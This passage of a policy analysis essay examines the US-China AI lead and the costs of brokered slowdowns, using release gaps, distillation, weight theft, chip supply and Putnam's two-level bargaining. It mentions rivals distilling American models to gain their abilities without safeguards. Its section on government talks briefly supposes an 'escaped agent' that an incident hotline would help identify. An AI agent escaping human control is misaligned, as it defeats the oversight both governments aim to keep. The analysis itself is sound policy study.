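The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost three months further back than Kimi. An open-weight gap depends on what companies decide to publish, and the strongest American labs don't publish their best weights, so this difference doesn't mean that the United States is almost three months behind China.

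Measuring the gap by open-weight releases can make China look further behind than it is. Willison was already using Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's paid service on October 23, twelve days before the weights came out (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Counting from that date, the gap at launch was 52 days. The measure also leaves out the closed models that Chinese companies make.

Comparisons of released models miss the models that labs have built but not released. Suppose the leading American lab finishes a model 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot finishes one 20 days before. The American lead is then 40 days longer than the gap between their release dates. Comparing models by country would be better than comparing them by license, but it would still miss unreleased models. In testimony to a House committee in April, Mahmood (2026) cited Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models had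 trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has been shrinking, so a three-year average is also a poor measure of its current size.

A broker that reads confidential reports can correct the public figures for how long American labs hold their models back, but not for how long Moonshot does, because Moonshot doesn't send it reports. The broker's own policies can also distort those figures. If the American labs agreed to delay releases by 60 days but kept developing models internally, their lead over China would look 60 days shorter on a chart like Raschka's, even though their actual lead hadn't changed. Senators who saw the chart might demand an end to the agreement.

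### What a delay costs

If American labs stopped all progress for six weeks while Chinese labs carried on as before, the American lead would shrink by six weeks. That is nearly half of a three-month lead and about a fifth of a seven-month one.

However, some of a follower's progress may come from copying the leader. If half of it does, and the copying stops when the leader stops, the follower gains only 21 days. A rival would also gain only 21 days if it voluntarily matched half the delay.

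| Progress the leader gives up | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| **2.5 days** | 3% | 1% |
| **42 days, with half the rival's progress copied** | 23% | 10% |
| **42 days, with no copying** | 45% | 20% |
| **60 days, with no copying** | 65% | 28% |
| **126 days, with no copying** | 135% | 59% |

In the AI Futures Project's simulation, the first row is roughly the lead lost to Anthropic's six-week training delay, and the last is the lead lost to a 60-day wait before every new model. A rule requiring such waits could eventually use up all of a three-month lead, while a training delay uses up almost none of it. Officials who object to "a six-week pause" because of China should first find out which activity would pause.

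Halving the loss is probably too generous at first, because a follower three months behind still has three months of the leader's published work to learn from. Suppose the follower makes half a day's progress each day through its own research, and the rest by copying at a rate proportional to the gap. It keeps pace with the leader when it is 93 days behind. If the leader then stops for 42 days, the lead falls to about 55 days, compared with 51 if the follower had kept the same pace through its own research alone.

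The benefit comes after the leader starts again. The follower then has less to copy and falls back, so after six months the lead has recovered to about 79 days. Without copying, two sides moving at the same speed would stay 51 days apart. Under these assumptions, a complete halt would erase the lead in about 129 days, compared with 93 if the follower copied nothing.

AI that speeds up research could also help a leader recover. If the American labs were moving twice as fast as the Chinese ones, they could make up 42 lost days in another 42 days. The trend so far gives little support for this, since Meserole and AISI both found that the gap had narrowed.

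A cautious government would allow less time than any of these calculations give. If the lead might be anything from two months to eight, and officials want to be sure of keeping one month of it, they can allow a complete halt of only one month. They could allow seven if they knew the lead was eight. Officials could therefore gain more time for safety from better intelligence about foreign labs than from a slightly longer lead.

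### Copying, theft and chips

American labs worry most about copying by distillation, in which a rival trains a model on their models' answers and gains their abilities without the safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Meserole told the subcommittee that he suspected the growth of distillation and the shrinking of the American lead were related. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to Just Security.

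Copying Fable 5 is unlikely to explain most of K3's gains, because Fable 5 came out on June 9, according to Raschka, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Five weeks is enough time to improve a model late in its training, but hardly enough to build one. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, relays Moonshot's reply that the gains came mainly from its own new designs, and adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after the American labs had tightened their defenses. That doesn't rule out copying either, because Moonshot could have collected answers beforehand. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, labs can also buy other people's conversations with American models, which is harder to stop than direct copying.

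No one outside Moonshot knows whether copying accounts for half of its progress or a tenth. The share affects which kind of delay has the smallest downside. A delay in training leaves the current models on sale, so Chinese labs can go on learning from them. Limiting a new model to trusted customers keeps Chinese labs from learning from models that capable, but only if every lab with a comparable model does the same, as Just Security notes. If three labs limit their models and a fourth sells to anyone, Chinese labs can learn from the fourth lab's model most of what they would have learned from the others.

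Theft can end a lead more abruptly, because a rival that steals a model's weights has the model immediately, however far behind it was. Suppose the chance of theft is 3 percent a month, or 31 percent over a year. A seven-month lead then gives an expected lead of about 148 days. If the labs halt completely for six weeks to improve security and cut the risk to 1 percent a month, the lead falls to 171 days, but the chance of losing it within a year falls to 11 percent. The expected lead is then about 152 days, slightly more than without the halt. If the lead were only three months, the same halt would reduce the expected lead from 65 days to 45. Delaying only a training run is a better trade-off than a complete halt.

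The United States has a large lead in chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. They also find that the amount of capacity added doubles every nine months. Construction can continue during a pause in training, so a lab that starts six weeks late can start with more chips. If AI agents do a growing share of research, the country with more chips can run more agents.

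Even so, the advantage has not been decisive, since Chinese labs got within a few months of the frontier with about a seventh of the American supply. The US government has not guarded it very closely either. At the June hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner (D-RI) objected to the administration allowing sales of advanced chips to China. He said he had asked every expert panel before the subcommittee for over a year whether this was a good idea, and no witness had said yes. The sales could help China catch up, which is the risk that led Trump to refuse a slowdown.

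### Bargaining at home and abroad

If Chinese labs slowed down as much as American ones, the American lead would stay the same and would no longer limit how long a slowdown could last. A domestic agreement could make it easier or harder to reach a deal with China to slow down together.

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Leaders negotiating with each other play two games at once. They bargain with each other, and each must also get the deal accepted at home by a legislature, an army or anyone else who could block it. Putnam called all the deals that would be accepted at home a country's "win-set." The countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

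Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how long labs must wait before using a new model for AI research. Chinese leaders won't accept less than 75 days, because they think a shorter wait would leave the American labs too far ahead. The American labs have never worked under such a rule and would lobby Congress against any wait over 60 days, so no deal is possible. Now suppose the US government had already brokered a 60-day wait among the American labs. After a year, the labs find the wait bearable and Congress sees that they are still in business, so the labs and Congress would both accept up to 90 days. Any wait between 75 and 90 days would then satisfy both countries.

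The domestic agreement also makes the American promise more reliable. Putnam separated voluntary defection, in which a government cheats, from involuntary defection, in which it means to comply but can't deliver. Five labs that each have a 95 percent chance of obeying will all obey only 77 percent of the time, if their decisions are independent. In the RAND game with a prize of 10 and a loss of 5, a player should be careful only if it thinks the other is at least 80 percent likely to be careful too. The American promise would fall just short. If a regulator could raise each lab's reliability to 99 percent, the total would be 95 percent. (In Katzke and Futerman's version, where the threshold is one in nine, even the unregulated labs would be reliable enough.)

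Inspectors already working inside the labs would also help, because American officials could offer to share some of what those inspectors find.

But how politicians sell the agreement at home can shrink both win-sets. Senators who voted for a pact because it would help beat China will probably reject a treaty that binds both countries equally. Chinese officials can quote those senators to colleagues who were inclined to trust Washington. Putnam called the effect of foreign pressure on domestic politics "reverberation" and warned that it could be negative as well as positive. Martindale reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models, so a campaign against distillation could have this effect even if it is meant to make a pause feasible.

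A small win-set can help a negotiator. If Congress would plainly reject any wait over 80 days, an American negotiator can hold out for one between 75 and 80. But if Congress would reject any wait over 70 days, no agreement is possible.

If the American government slows its labs first, without conditions, it can also weaken its bargaining position by giving up a concession it might have traded. Washington could instead broker a short delay among American labs and offer to extend it for as long as China matched it. A six-week delay would use up at most half of a three-month lead, and the matched extension would not shrink the lead further.

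In Putnam's main example, the 1978 Bonn summit of rich countries, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Some officials in each country had already wanted their own government's concession but had been losing the argument, and the international deal helped them win it. American lab leaders who want a slowdown might gain in the same way from a Chinese offer. Amodei wants Washington to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. That position is easier to defend in Congress than in Beijing, where relaxing the controls would be an obvious request in return.

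### What the governments have agreed so far

The first concrete steps came in September 2026, the same month as the labs' appeal. After a summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel as a hotline for reporting incidents. It could stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what any lab may build.

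Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, both countries' official accounts recorded that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

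Still, the September and November talks matter for domestic politics, Putnam's second level. Trump, who had said that whoever wins AI wins everything, also said that he and his rival needed common guardrails, and an official who favored pacing could quote him. But Trump could support human control of weapons and oppose any slowdown without contradicting himself, so his call for guardrails is weak evidence that the American win-set includes a delay.

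On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact." *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No government has signed it yet, so it binds nobody. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could weaken the text.

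Common disclosure rules would nonetheless help a broker, because if Chinese and American labs reported incidents in the same form, each government could compare the other's reports with what it knew about its own labs. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That reverses the order in which a domestic agreement comes first and makes an international one easier. The reversal makes some sense for Britain, since a British law could do little about labs in California, but Britain would enter the talks with fewer rules of its own to offer as a model.

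### What Beijing does with its own labs

A matched slowdown would also require Beijing to make its labs comply. Outsiders know more about Beijing's general power over companies than about how it coordinates AI labs.

China's government has divided up work among companies before. In 2017 the science ministry named Baidu to lead on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. In 2025 regulators discouraged technology companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, partly to help Chinese chip makers. That same year officials called in electric car and solar panel makers and pressed them to stop their price wars. The solar campaign also aimed to cut excess capacity, so it was close to a brokered limit on output. Chinese officials did not have to wait for a legislature to grant an antitrust exemption.

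The known arrangements on safety are less strict. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments through an industry alliance with close ties to the government, including a promise to test their models for dangers. Two months later several Chinese research institutions formed a network to represent the country in international work on AI safety. Neither arrangement limits how fast a lab may develop its models, and the filing system for AI products mainly covers what reaches the public.

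Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba compete for the same customers and cut prices to win them, so Chinese labs do not behave like one national competitor. But they share much of their progress when they publish their models' weights, and Moonshot built its earlier Kimi K2 on a design close to DeepSeek's. Publishing lets the labs build on each other's research without a broker, although American labs can study the same models.

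It is also unclear whether Beijing has ever asked a lab to slow down. From late July until K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Chinese labs released only smaller, faster models and no flagships, as 佘 complained at the time. American defenses against distillation, a chip shortage, or the ordinary timing of product launches might explain the gap. If Chinese officials had quietly ordered a three-month pause, it would have looked the same from Washington. Chinese officials have the same difficulty with OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses. To tell a pause from a secret training run, each government would need to know what was running in the other country's largest data centers, and nothing either government has announced so far would provide that information.
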